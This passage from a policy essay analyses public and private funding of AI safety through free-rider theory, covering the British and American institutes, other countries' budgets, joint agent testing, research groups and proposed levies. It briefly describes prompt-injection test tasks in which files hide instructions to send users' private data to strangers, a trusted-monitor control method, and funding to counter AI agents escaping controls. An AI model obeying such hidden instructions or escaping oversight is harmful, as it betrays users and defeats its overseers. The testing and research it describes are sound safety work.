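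Free classifiers therefore do little against deliberate misuse, where safety depends mostly on the least careful user. Closed models usually reach a dangerous ability before open ones do, and that delay offers some protection. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

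GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used different tasks and estimated the gap in hacking ability at about 5.7 months.

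During those months, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards, while defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Once an open model catches up, people can run it privately without safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The open model may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

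In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models continued to lag behind closed ones by the same amount of time, they would reach that level between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether they would.

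## What states spend on AI safety institutes and international assessments

The British institute that ran those hacking tests has a planned budget of £60 million a year. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million, although most frontier developers are based in the United States. Under the exploitation hypothesis, the United States would be expected to spend more than Britain. Most corrections for what the two figures leave out would not close the gap.

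### Britain's institute

Britain started in 2023 with £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government's June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sum covers four years, and in October 2025 Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), published annual figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

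This was a cut of 9% in cash terms, and inflation would make the real cut larger each year. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". Its overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation and total £58.5 billion over the four years. The institute would get 0.4% of that total. DSIT also warned that it might move money between years, so actual spending may differ from these plans.

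The plan lasted a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years this sum would cover, although it gave a yearly figure for another item in the same package, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the £120 million on Budget day and did not give a period either.

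The annual budget depends heavily on the period the funding covers. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million.

| If the extra £120 million covers | Yearly budget, with the planned £60 million | In dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | £180 million | $242 million |
| Two years | £120 million | $161 million |
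| Three years | £100 million | $134 million |
| Five years | £84 million | $113 million |

Three years seems most likely, because that period would run from the next financial year to the end of DSIT's plan. But this is a guess, so the comparisons below use £60 million, the lowest reasonable figure and the one least favourable to Britain.

The October Budget also funded related work. Koopman lists £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence, £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. With the institute's £120 million, the total is £479 million.

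Most of the cybersecurity spending shouldn't count as a contribution to other countries' safety. Fixing a security flaw in a British hospital's network protects that hospital, whereas any government can use a published method for testing models. The biosecurity spending is harder to classify, since detecting a new pathogen early in Britain could help everyone.

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also contributing to the biosecurity work. They will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new laboratory, for which the British government is paying £100 million. At list price, the credits are worth up to twice the government's contribution, but they cost the companies less than list price to provide.

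### The American centre

Under President Biden, the US government set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, according to the agreement text quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

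The administration has since asked for more. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials, said the agency's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. (NIST's starting figure is a little above Congress's maximum. The agency may be adding money from elsewhere in its budget.)

The proposed increase is striking because NIST as a whole would shrink. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, while roughly tripling CAISI's share of that funding, to 3.8%. A lack of money at NIST does not explain why the centre is small. In 2026 Congress put $405.3 million of NIST's research account into projects that individual members had chosen, about 40 times what it allowed CAISI.

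Some of the extra money would buy a national advantage. Gates and Szakal's first aim for the larger centre is to speed up American innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The centre would also test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which is closer to a public good. Its analysis of leading Chinese models could serve either purpose. Because CAISI's work has both national and shared benefits, even counting the full $28 million would overstate the American contribution to shared safety. The same is true to some extent of Britain's institute, since British ministers present it as part of national security.

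Congress has considered several other figures.

| Decision or proposal | Yearly sum for the centre | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| NIST's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Sent to Congress |
| Bill to authorise the centre, 2027–2032 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million | Withdrawn by its sponsor |

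The bill would make the centre permanent in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee voted for the bill unanimously even though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year "insufficient". Obernolte proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to settle it later.

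The House's 2027 spending bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say this is $119 million below the 2026 level. Gates and Szakal don't give CAISI's share of the House figure, and the total doesn't reveal it, because NIST could expand the centre and cut something else.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 spending bills on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research the committee wants NIST and two other science agencies to support in order to make the country more competitive.

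A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, and the House and Senate have not settled the amounts or the conditions attached to them, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's level, so about $10 million is still the best figure for CAISI.

Requests from outside government for more funding have come mostly from advocacy groups, universities and smaller firms. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the research group FAR.AI and the software company Workday, but no frontier developer signed in its own name.

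### Does the rest of American spending close the gap?

It is unfair to judge the United States only by CAISI's $10 million, since NIST has $55 million for AI in all. But even $55 million is only about two thirds of the $80 million that Britain plans to spend on its institute, and the American economy is nearly eight times as large as Britain's. Some of NIST's AI work is also ordinary measurement science, which has little to do with dangerous models.

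Defence and intelligence agencies do a good deal more. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded programmes to make AI systems resistant to attack and to measure what they can do. The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center, and the Energy Department has nuclear-weapons experts who can judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a bomb. In November 2024 the American institute formed a joint testing group with these and other departments. Part of this spending is classified, and the rest is mixed into much larger programmes.

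Britain's £60 million is about $20 for every $1 million of its GDP. At that rate the United States would spend roughly $620 million a year, about $570 million more than NIST's $55 million. For the American burden to be heavier relative to GDP, hidden spending on AI safety by defence and intelligence agencies would have to exceed that difference. This is possible for a government with a defence budget of around $1 trillion. However, Britain's intelligence agencies, defence ministry and cyber security centre also test AI, and a fair comparison would have to include their spending too.

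Research grants probably help the American case less than one might expect. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, currently has a budget of about $8.75 billion. If 1% of that went to work relevant to AI safety, it would be $88 million. But 1% of the 2026/27 budget of UKRI, Britain's main research funder, would be £92 million, or $124 million. (UKRI covers medical research and the NSF mostly doesn't, so these aren't quite equivalent.)

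Cuts to general science funding could also cancel out an increase for CAISI. *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, says the House bill would cut the NSF's budget by $1.75 billion, or 20%, and that the president had asked for a cut of nearly 55%. If safety research gets 1% of the NSF's budget and is cut by the same 20%, it would lose $17.5 million, slightly more than the $17.0 million that NIST's request would add to CAISI's budget.

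### Institutes in other countries

The next table compares the British and American figures with those for five other jurisdictions. The figures for those five are mostly the sums governments announced when they created the institutes or the programmes that house them, and some may have changed since. The dollar amounts use approximate exchange rates, and the last column uses rounded 2025 GDP figures.

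| Jurisdiction | Sum and origin | Period | US dollars per year | Dollars per $1 million of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | £60 million (DSIT's plan, 2025) | One year | 80 million | 20 |
| Singapore | S$50 million (Digital Trust Centre, 2022) | Five years, assumed | 8 million | 13 |
| Canada | C$50 million (launch, 2024) | Five years | 7 million | 3.1 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million (national AI plan, 2025) | Four years, assumed | 5 million | 2.7 |
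| European Union | €46.5 million (AI Office, 2024) | Five years, assumed | 11 million | 0.5 |
| United States | Up to $10 million (appropriation for 2026) | One year | 10 million | 0.3 |
| India | 204.6 million rupees (IndiaAI Mission, 2024) | Five years | 0.5 million | 0.1 |

Several of these institutes do different jobs. The EU's AI Office enforces the parts of the AI Act that apply to general-purpose models, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who test models. Its initial budget is best read as the start-up cost of a regulator. India's money covers a programme of "safe and trusted" AI projects, many of them at universities. Singapore's institute grew out of an existing centre that also worked on privacy technology, and part of the S$50 million was for work unrelated to advanced models.

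Four other countries have institutes whose costs are hard to separate from those of their hosts. Japan's belongs to a government agency for information technology, and South Korea's belongs to a large public research institute. France's national institute, launched in early 2025 without creating a new organisation, coordinates existing bodies such as the cyber security agency and the computer science institute Inria, which pay for the work from their own budgets. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is also a network, made up of universities, state think tanks and laboratories.

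The most serious gap is the omission of China, the other leading AI power. Chinese public bodies test models for compliance with the country's content rules, and state laboratories publish safety research. Counting only money labelled for an institute would put China's contribution at zero, which is certainly wrong.

Comparing staff numbers would avoid the problems with exchange rates and time periods, but institutes don't count the same people. Britain's institute usually reports its number of technical staff, which is over 100. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, including policy and legal staff. South Korea's institute planned to have about 30 staff when it opened. The American bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

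### The largest state carries one of the lightest burdens

The hypothesis predicts that jurisdictions with larger GDPs spend a larger share of GDP on their institutes. Among the seven jurisdictions, the rank correlation between GDP and that share is about −0.5, treating Britain and India as tied in GDP. It is −0.4 without the United States, and about −0.5 if US spending is counted as NIST's whole $55 million instead of CAISI's $10 million.

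The data do not establish that small states generally pay more than large ones, because a correlation of this strength could easily arise by chance with only seven members, and three of the seven periods are assumptions. The data do show that the largest state is not paying the most. For the United States to reach even Canada's burden, Congress would have to give CAISI nearly $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have authorised.

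The American burden looks even smaller relative to AI activity. Britain's institute costs 1.4% of private AI investment in Britain in 2025, as counted by Stanford HAI. CAISI costs 0.0035% of private AI investment in the United States, so the British burden is almost 400 times as large by this measure. Counting the whole $55 million lowers the ratio to about 70. No plausible correction to the institute budgets would make the American burden larger than the British one.

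Shares of total spending come closer to Olson's definition. Britain pays about two thirds of the total in the table and has 6% of the group's combined GDP, while the United States pays 8% and has nearly half the GDP. If benefits roughly follow GDP, Britain is the exploited party. Its payment would match its benefit only if it received two thirds of the total benefit, which is hard to believe because the work mostly consists of testing models that people use all over the world.

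This result reflects Britain's spending more than any general pattern. The other six together spend only about $41 million a year. Excluding Britain raises the American share to roughly a quarter, which is still about half of what its GDP would imply.

### Who pays for shared international work

International assessments cost much less than institutes, and Britain has again done more than would be expected for its size. It hosted the summit that led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and its institute helps to run the secretariat. The institute's £60 million probably already covers the staff who do this work, so adding the report to Britain's contribution would count their salaries twice.

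Much of the remaining cost is experts' time, which is mostly paid for by the universities and institutes that employ them. If each of 100 contributors gave ten days' work worth $1,000 a day, their time would be worth $1 million, and no government's budget would list it. The countries with the most AI researchers would account for a large part of that sum. The American government supported the first edition but declined to back the 2026 one. American researchers still contributed to it, so the country's share of the work can be quite different from its government's share.

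Each member of the international network of AI safety institutes also pays its own people to take part in joint tests. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The American share was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. Britain has since taken over coordinating the network.

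The United Nations panel is the only body in this group with a cost-sharing system similar to NATO's for pipelines. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and expected the UN's existing staff to support it. To the extent that the UN's regular budget pays for that support, every member state contributes a fixed percentage. The United States owes 22%, China about 20% and Britain 4%.

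On a panel costing $5 million a year, a fixed formula would set the American share at $1.1 million and the British share at $200,000. Britain pays more than the United States for institutes, where each country chooses how much to spend. But the formula only determines what members owe. In early 2026 the United States was more than $2 billion behind on its regular UN dues, and it voted against appointing the panel's members. The formula also caps the American share at 22%, somewhat below the country's share of world GDP, so if benefits follow GDP, the United States would not bear more than its share of the cost even by paying in full.

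### Why the leading AI power spends so little

A change of government doesn't explain the $10 million maximum for the American institute, because Congress set the same maximum in fiscal 2024, when Biden was president. The Trump administration changed the institute's name and purpose, and later asked for two and a half times as much money. Britain kept its institute after its governing party changed in July 2024. American politics has had a clearer effect on international work, where the government withdrew support from projects it had once backed.

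American companies' own testing is a more promising explanation. All five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of computing power belong to American companies. Just 1% of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be more than Britain's institute was due to get in a year. The companies already have the staff, chips and models, so Congress might reasonably see less need for public testing. If company spending counts towards a country's contribution, the United States is very probably the largest contributor in absolute terms.

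That would answer a different question, though, because taxpayers don't bear the cost and a company's test of its own product can't replace an independent one. Lawmakers also showed little sign of reasoning this way. Obernolte argued that $20 million was too little for the centre's duties and withdrew the larger figure because the right amount was unclear. In the debate, committee members seemed more unsure what a new agency should cost than confident that companies were already dealing with the problem.

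Or the United States may be relying on Britain to test AI models. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the British institute tests the most powerful models before their release. Nearly all of those models are American. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the US government. If American officials see the results, they get expert testing of their own country's products partly at British expense.

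In the basic model this shouldn't happen. If the American government valued public testing in proportion to the size of its AI industry, Britain's $80 million would meet only a fraction of American demand, and the American government would spend a great deal itself. It spends so little that it seems either to put a low value on public testing or to think it is getting enough from companies and classified programmes. The budget figures don't show which explanation is right. Plümper and Neumayer found the same identification problem in NATO.

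There is no sign over time that the United States cuts back when Britain spends more, either. NIST asked for its increase in the first half of 2026, when Britain's planned budget was flat. Britain announced an increase in October, while the American request was still before Congress. Both governments seem to have been responding to the same events. Hürriyet Daily News links the British decision to growing alarm after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing.

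If Congress grants NIST's full request, U.S. spending will rise from $0.3 to $0.9 per $1 million of GDP, which is more than the EU spends but well below Australia's level. British spending would rise from $20 to about $34 per $1 million of GDP if the extra £120 million covers three years.

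## Small contributors that give more than their share

Relative to GDP, Britain and Singapore spend at least 40 times as much on their AI safety institutes as the United States does. Olson and Zeckhauser had to explain a similar exception, Portugal, which spent 7.7% of its national product on defence in 1964, while Greece, which was somewhat richer per head, spent 4.2%. At Greece's rate, Portugal would have spent about $120 million instead of $220 million.

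Zeckhauser attributed the difference to Portugal's fight to keep its colonies. A small member can carry a very heavy burden and still add little to the total. Portugal's entire defence budget was only 0.4% of the American one.

### Why a small member might pay more

Caring more is not a strong explanation by itself for why some small members give more than their share. In the model, what matters is the total value a member places on the good, not how strongly each citizen feels. In the earlier example, Big values defence at 6 and Small at 2, so Small could care twice as much and still pay nothing. Income effects soften this result, but the citizens of a very small country would still have to care enormously for it to value the good more than a superpower does.

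Rewards that go only to contributors are a better explanation. Olson called these selective incentives. Pedersen and colleagues describe how small European states joined operations in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria partly to gain status and recognition as loyal allies. Countries that did not join got none of that recognition, however much they benefited from the operations.

Olson and Zeckhauser noted that some allies may also supply extra forces in return for more say over an alliance's policy. The gap in contributions can then grow, because an ally that gets the policy it wants values the alliance more and so contributes more, while the allies that gave way contribute less.

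Small members may also find their first contributions cheap. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a small country could buy a sizeable conventional force with the first few percent of its income, because soldiers become more expensive as an army recruits a larger share of the population. In AI safety, some useful work costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so a small state or research group can specialise in it.

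### Singapore

Singapore trains no frontier models. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), its digital minister explained the country's interest in safety by comparing AI with aviation. Singapore makes no aircraft, but it could not run a thriving air hub without worrying about how others build and maintain them.

Teo was just as open about the commercial motive in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (May 2026), where she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Singapore can't outspend the biggest spenders on AI, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology. Singapore also has a diplomatic motive. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), Teo described it as a "trusted node", a country that can keep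 buying the most advanced technology because suppliers believe it won't misuse what they sell.

These are all private benefits, and much of the testing programme is consistent with seeking them. In October 2026 the government launched a starter kit for testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit was a response to agents behaving in unintended ways. The government also announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Other countries can copy a testing guide, but accreditation mainly helps companies in Singapore that want to know which testers to trust, and the testers themselves. An earlier pilot, which paired testing firms with companies already using AI, was partly meant to grow the testing market (GovInsider, *Singapore introduces three new AI governance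 initiatives*).

Singapore's work with other institutes is closer to a public good. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine governments and institutions tested AI agents together. Britain led the cybersecurity tests, and Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

Singapore's part used 158 tasks. Some were requests for an agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests that included a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger. The partners translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including French and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two models with its own testing software. People and two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Singapore also wrote the guides for the human judges and led the analysis.

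This kind of work is cheap. Checking every task in nine languages for both agents would mean reading 2,844 records. At ten minutes each, that would take one person 474 hours, or about 12 weeks. Fluent speakers of all nine languages were harder to find, and no single institute was likely to have them. Kenya, with a far smaller budget than any frontier developer, wrote ten new fraud tasks, while the United States did not take part.

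The 2025 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, shows another cost advantage. It reflects the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Many of them probably had another reason to be in Singapore, which was hosting a machine-learning conference for some 8,500 people at about the same time (*Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, 2025).

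Singapore's good relations with both superpowers mattered more than the timing. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The US or Chinese government would have found it harder to assemble that group, however much it spent. The first edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The second added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse.

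A list of priorities helps other countries only if researchers and funders act on it. Teo mentioned offers of funding in May 2026 but gave no amounts.

Singapore has gained something from its effort. In June 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement with the country on testing frontier models (Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*), and Anthropic signed one in October when it opened a Singapore office. Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reports that Anthropic promised technical exchanges but not priority access to unreleased models. Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which led a $30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026. GIC invests for profit, though, and nothing suggests that it shapes the country's safety policy.

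Koh also gives a rough measure of Singapore's AI use. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Anthropic's Claude models relative to population, at nearly six times the level its size would predict. With about 6 million people, it therefore uses Claude about as much as a typical country of 36 million. This is still far below American use, so heavy use alone would not make Singapore a "large" member in Olson's sense, and the private benefits explain its spending better.

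### What Britain and Canada get

Britain said it founded its institute because only governments have the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security risks, and because evidence from the institute would support international rules (UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). The AI Security Institute now lists "to shape global policymaking" among its aims.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with bringing technical experts into government for less than private-sector pay. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. When those bodies use Britain's testing software, they also adopt some British decisions about how to test.

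Early access to new models is the most valuable private benefit but also the least secure, because the institute has no legal power to demand it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official said the reason was that "they're American companies".

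The White House reversed the request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a large member can't credibly threaten to exclude a small one. AI testing is far from that model, since Washington did exclude Britain, with little apparent harm to itself. The exclusion evidently didn't deter British ministers, who announced the extra £120 million for the institute the same month.

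The economic benefit is harder to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that an "organic ecosystem" of firms and think tanks around the institute and the Bletchley summit has created 12,500 jobs and adds over £1 billion a year to the economy. If the institute accounted for even 6% of that £1 billion, its contribution would match its planned budget. But two of their three examples, Faculty AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are older than the institute, and many of the 12,500 workers would otherwise have good jobs elsewhere. The government's forecast of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 depends on further policies.

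Canada's case is more modest. Its institute's C$50 million was about 2% of a 2024 AI package of C$2.4 billion, most of it for computing power. Canada already had a strong research community, including Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, so there were researchers to fund. Canada also gets access to other countries' work. Its institute has a partnership with Britain's, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) argues that members of the international network save time and money by not repeating one another's research. This saving is a reason to join but not to pay much, because a member that contributes little can still read the results.

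### Research groups with little or no AI revenue

Some of the most influential safety work comes from groups that sell no frontier models. The figures for three of them are approximate.

| Group | Funding | Staff | Influential output | Who used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $17 million from the Audacious Project, 2024 | About 30 in 2025 | Responsible scaling policies | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
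| Redwood Research | $25 million from Open Philanthropy, 2021–2023 | 10 to 15 | AI control | Britain's institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| EleutherAI | Money and computing power from Stability AI, Hugging Face and others | About two dozen in 2023 | The Pythia models | Academic researchers |

METR tests what AI models can do without human help. Before it took its present name, its staff worked out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it has matching safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish something similar. (Several developers have since weakened their promises.)

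Redwood Research studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In one of its methods, a weaker but trusted model reads the code that a stronger model writes and sends the most suspicious parts to a person. Redwood published this work in December 2023, and Britain's institute later formed a team on the subject. Few conference papers deal with the problem, so a dozen people can make a difference that they could hardly make in a crowded field such as image recognition.

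EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Each of its Pythia models comes with 154 versions saved during training, so researchers can study how a model changes as it learns. A company could easily have released something similar, but most had commercial reasons not to.

Universities contribute less visibly. University researchers in Zurich, Illinois, Toronto and Beijing led the work on four datasets that supplied 94 of the 158 tasks in Singapore's part of the joint exercise. The governments adapted these tasks instead of writing them from scratch.

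### Whose contribution is it?

A small group may not be a small contributor if it spends somebody else's money. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much of the money for Redwood's work therefore came from Facebook shares, even though Meta has no known grant programme for outside safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. If donors like these give away profits from Anthropic shares, an "independent" group's funding will come from the success of a company it may have to evaluate.

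Company gifts raise the same problem more directly. Stability AI supplied the computing power to train Pythia. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, received $152 million in 2025 to build open models for science. The chipmaker Nvidia provided $77 million of it and the National Science Foundation the rest. METR has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used their free credits and model access. Apollo Research and FAR.AI also need developers' cooperation to study unreleased models.

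A dozen small groups appear to be giving far more than their share when contributions are counted by recipient. But if one or two very rich donors pay for most of these groups, then counted by donor, philanthropy looks a lot like Olson and Zeckhauser's alliance, in which the largest members pay a disproportionate share.

Neither count includes the pay that staff give up. If 20 researchers each give up $300,000 a year by not working for an AI company, together they contribute $6 million a year, which could be more than the group's largest grant. Some of them would dislike working for an AI company, so their sacrifice may be smaller than that.

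### Anthropic before it had a product

Anthropic was a small contributor for its first two years, though it is now too large to count as one. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022, and didn't release its chatbot, Claude, to customers until March 2023.

By then Anthropic had published some of its best-known safety research, including early work on interpreting the internals of language models and on "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. It had also released about 39,000 records of people trying to make its models misbehave, so that other researchers could study them. Google had vastly more money and many more researchers. Anthropic seems to have done this early work mainly out of conviction, since its founders had left a larger company partly over disagreements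 about safety.

Anthropic was also motivated by private benefits. Constitutional AI helped it build Claude, and a reputation for safety helped it recruit. The interpretability research had no obvious commercial use at the time, so it is better evidence of conviction. The company's decision in 2022 to hold back an early version of Claude is also better evidence, because it may have let OpenAI take the lead with ChatGPT a few months later.

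Anthropic's safety papers on the Future of Life Institute's list rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while its revenue grew many times faster. It therefore published fewer safety papers per dollar of revenue as it grew, the opposite of what we would expect if larger companies contributed more than their share. However, a company with almost no revenue will always look very generous by this measure.

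### Exceptions that fit too easily

A defender of the hypothesis can explain each of these cases. Singapore wants to be an AI hub, Britain wants influence, Redwood's donors care deeply about AI safety, and Anthropic wanted a reputation. These explanations may be true, but as with Greece and Turkey in NATO, they were offered only after the contributions had been made.

If a desire for influence explains Britain's spending, it would seem to give the United States reason to spend heavily too. CSIS argued in 2024 that the United States should lead the network of institutes because its standards would mostly affect American companies. Yet the American institute has remained small. One could reply that the White House can get by asking what Britain has to pay for, as it did in September 2026. That is reasonable, but like the influence explanation, it was made after the fact.

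Singapore's commercial motive can't be the whole explanation. The United Arab Emirates also wants to be an AI hub and has plenty of money, but it was not a founding member of the network.

A harder test is whether spending changes when the supposed benefit disappears. After Portugal left Angola in 1975, its defence spending fell to roughly half its wartime share of national income by the end of the decade. Britain's seventeen-day loss of access to new models was too short to provide a similar test. If access is what Britain is paying for, a long loss should lead it to spend less on testing models or move the money to something else.

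The best test of free-riding is how small contributors respond when a large one pays more. If Britain and Singapore are filling a gap left by the United States, they should cut back once Congress gives the US institute more money. If they are paying for influence, trade or prestige, they should keep spending, and might even spend more to stay ahead. NIST has requested an increase of only $17 million, which is probably too little to show the difference, but the $100 million that Obernolte proposed might be enough.

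## Levies and size-based fees for AI oversight

A company that owes a levy by law can't cut its payment when a rival pays more, whereas Britain and Singapore can still choose how much to contribute. In the earlier example with two allies, Small had little reason to agree to share costs, but a government with authority over both would not need Small's consent. It could charge Big 6 and Small 2 and buy the efficient 8 units.

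A small levy may change who pays without changing the total. Suppose the government charges Small for 1 unit of defence and buys it. Big wants 6 units in all, so it now buys 5 instead of 6. AI developers might react similarly, for example by giving less to outside researchers once they have to pay for an oversight body. This is less likely if the levy pays for something developers would never have bought, such as an inspector they don't control.

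### How the rules decide who pays

A levy's base is the quantity it applies to, such as revenue, users or computing power, and its rate is the charge per unit of that base. Firms below a levy's threshold pay nothing, and a cap limits what any one firm pays.

Many oversight levies start from a budget. The regulator sets the rate by dividing its costs by the total base. Suppose an oversight body costs $65.2 million a year and oversees three developers, with revenues of $60 billion, $5 billion and $0.2 billion. The rate for a levy on revenue would then be 0.1%.

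| Rule | $60 billion developer | $5 billion developer | $0.2 billion developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal fees | $21.7 million | $21.7 million | $21.7 million |
| Proportional to revenue | $60.0 million | $5.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Proportional, firms under $500 million exempt | $60.2 million | $5.0 million | 0 |
| Proportional, no firm pays over $40 million | $40.0 million | $24.2 million | $1.0 million |

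Equal fees would take nearly 11% of the smallest developer's revenue and 0.04% of the largest's. Exempting the smallest developer adds only about $185,000 a year to the largest's fee, because the smallest has so little revenue to charge. Capping the largest developer's fee has a much bigger effect. The body still needs $65.2 million, so the other two developers have to make up the difference, and their rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%.

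Under the proportional rule, the largest developer pays 92% of the cost. It is exploited in Olson's sense only if it gets less than 92% of the benefit, so choosing a base for the levy raises the same problem as choosing a denominator. With a levy, however, a legislature or regulator has to choose the base, and that choice determines what each company pays.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois will both start charging large AI developers in January 2027. The final version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers fund the office under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which has the department charge them "in pro rata shares" for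 all direct and indirect costs of administering the law.

A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

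"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office cost $10 million a year and only Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had to pay. The table uses rounded 2025 revenue ($400 billion for Google's parent and $200 billion for Meta) and Epoch AI's estimates of computing power.

| Basis for shares | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
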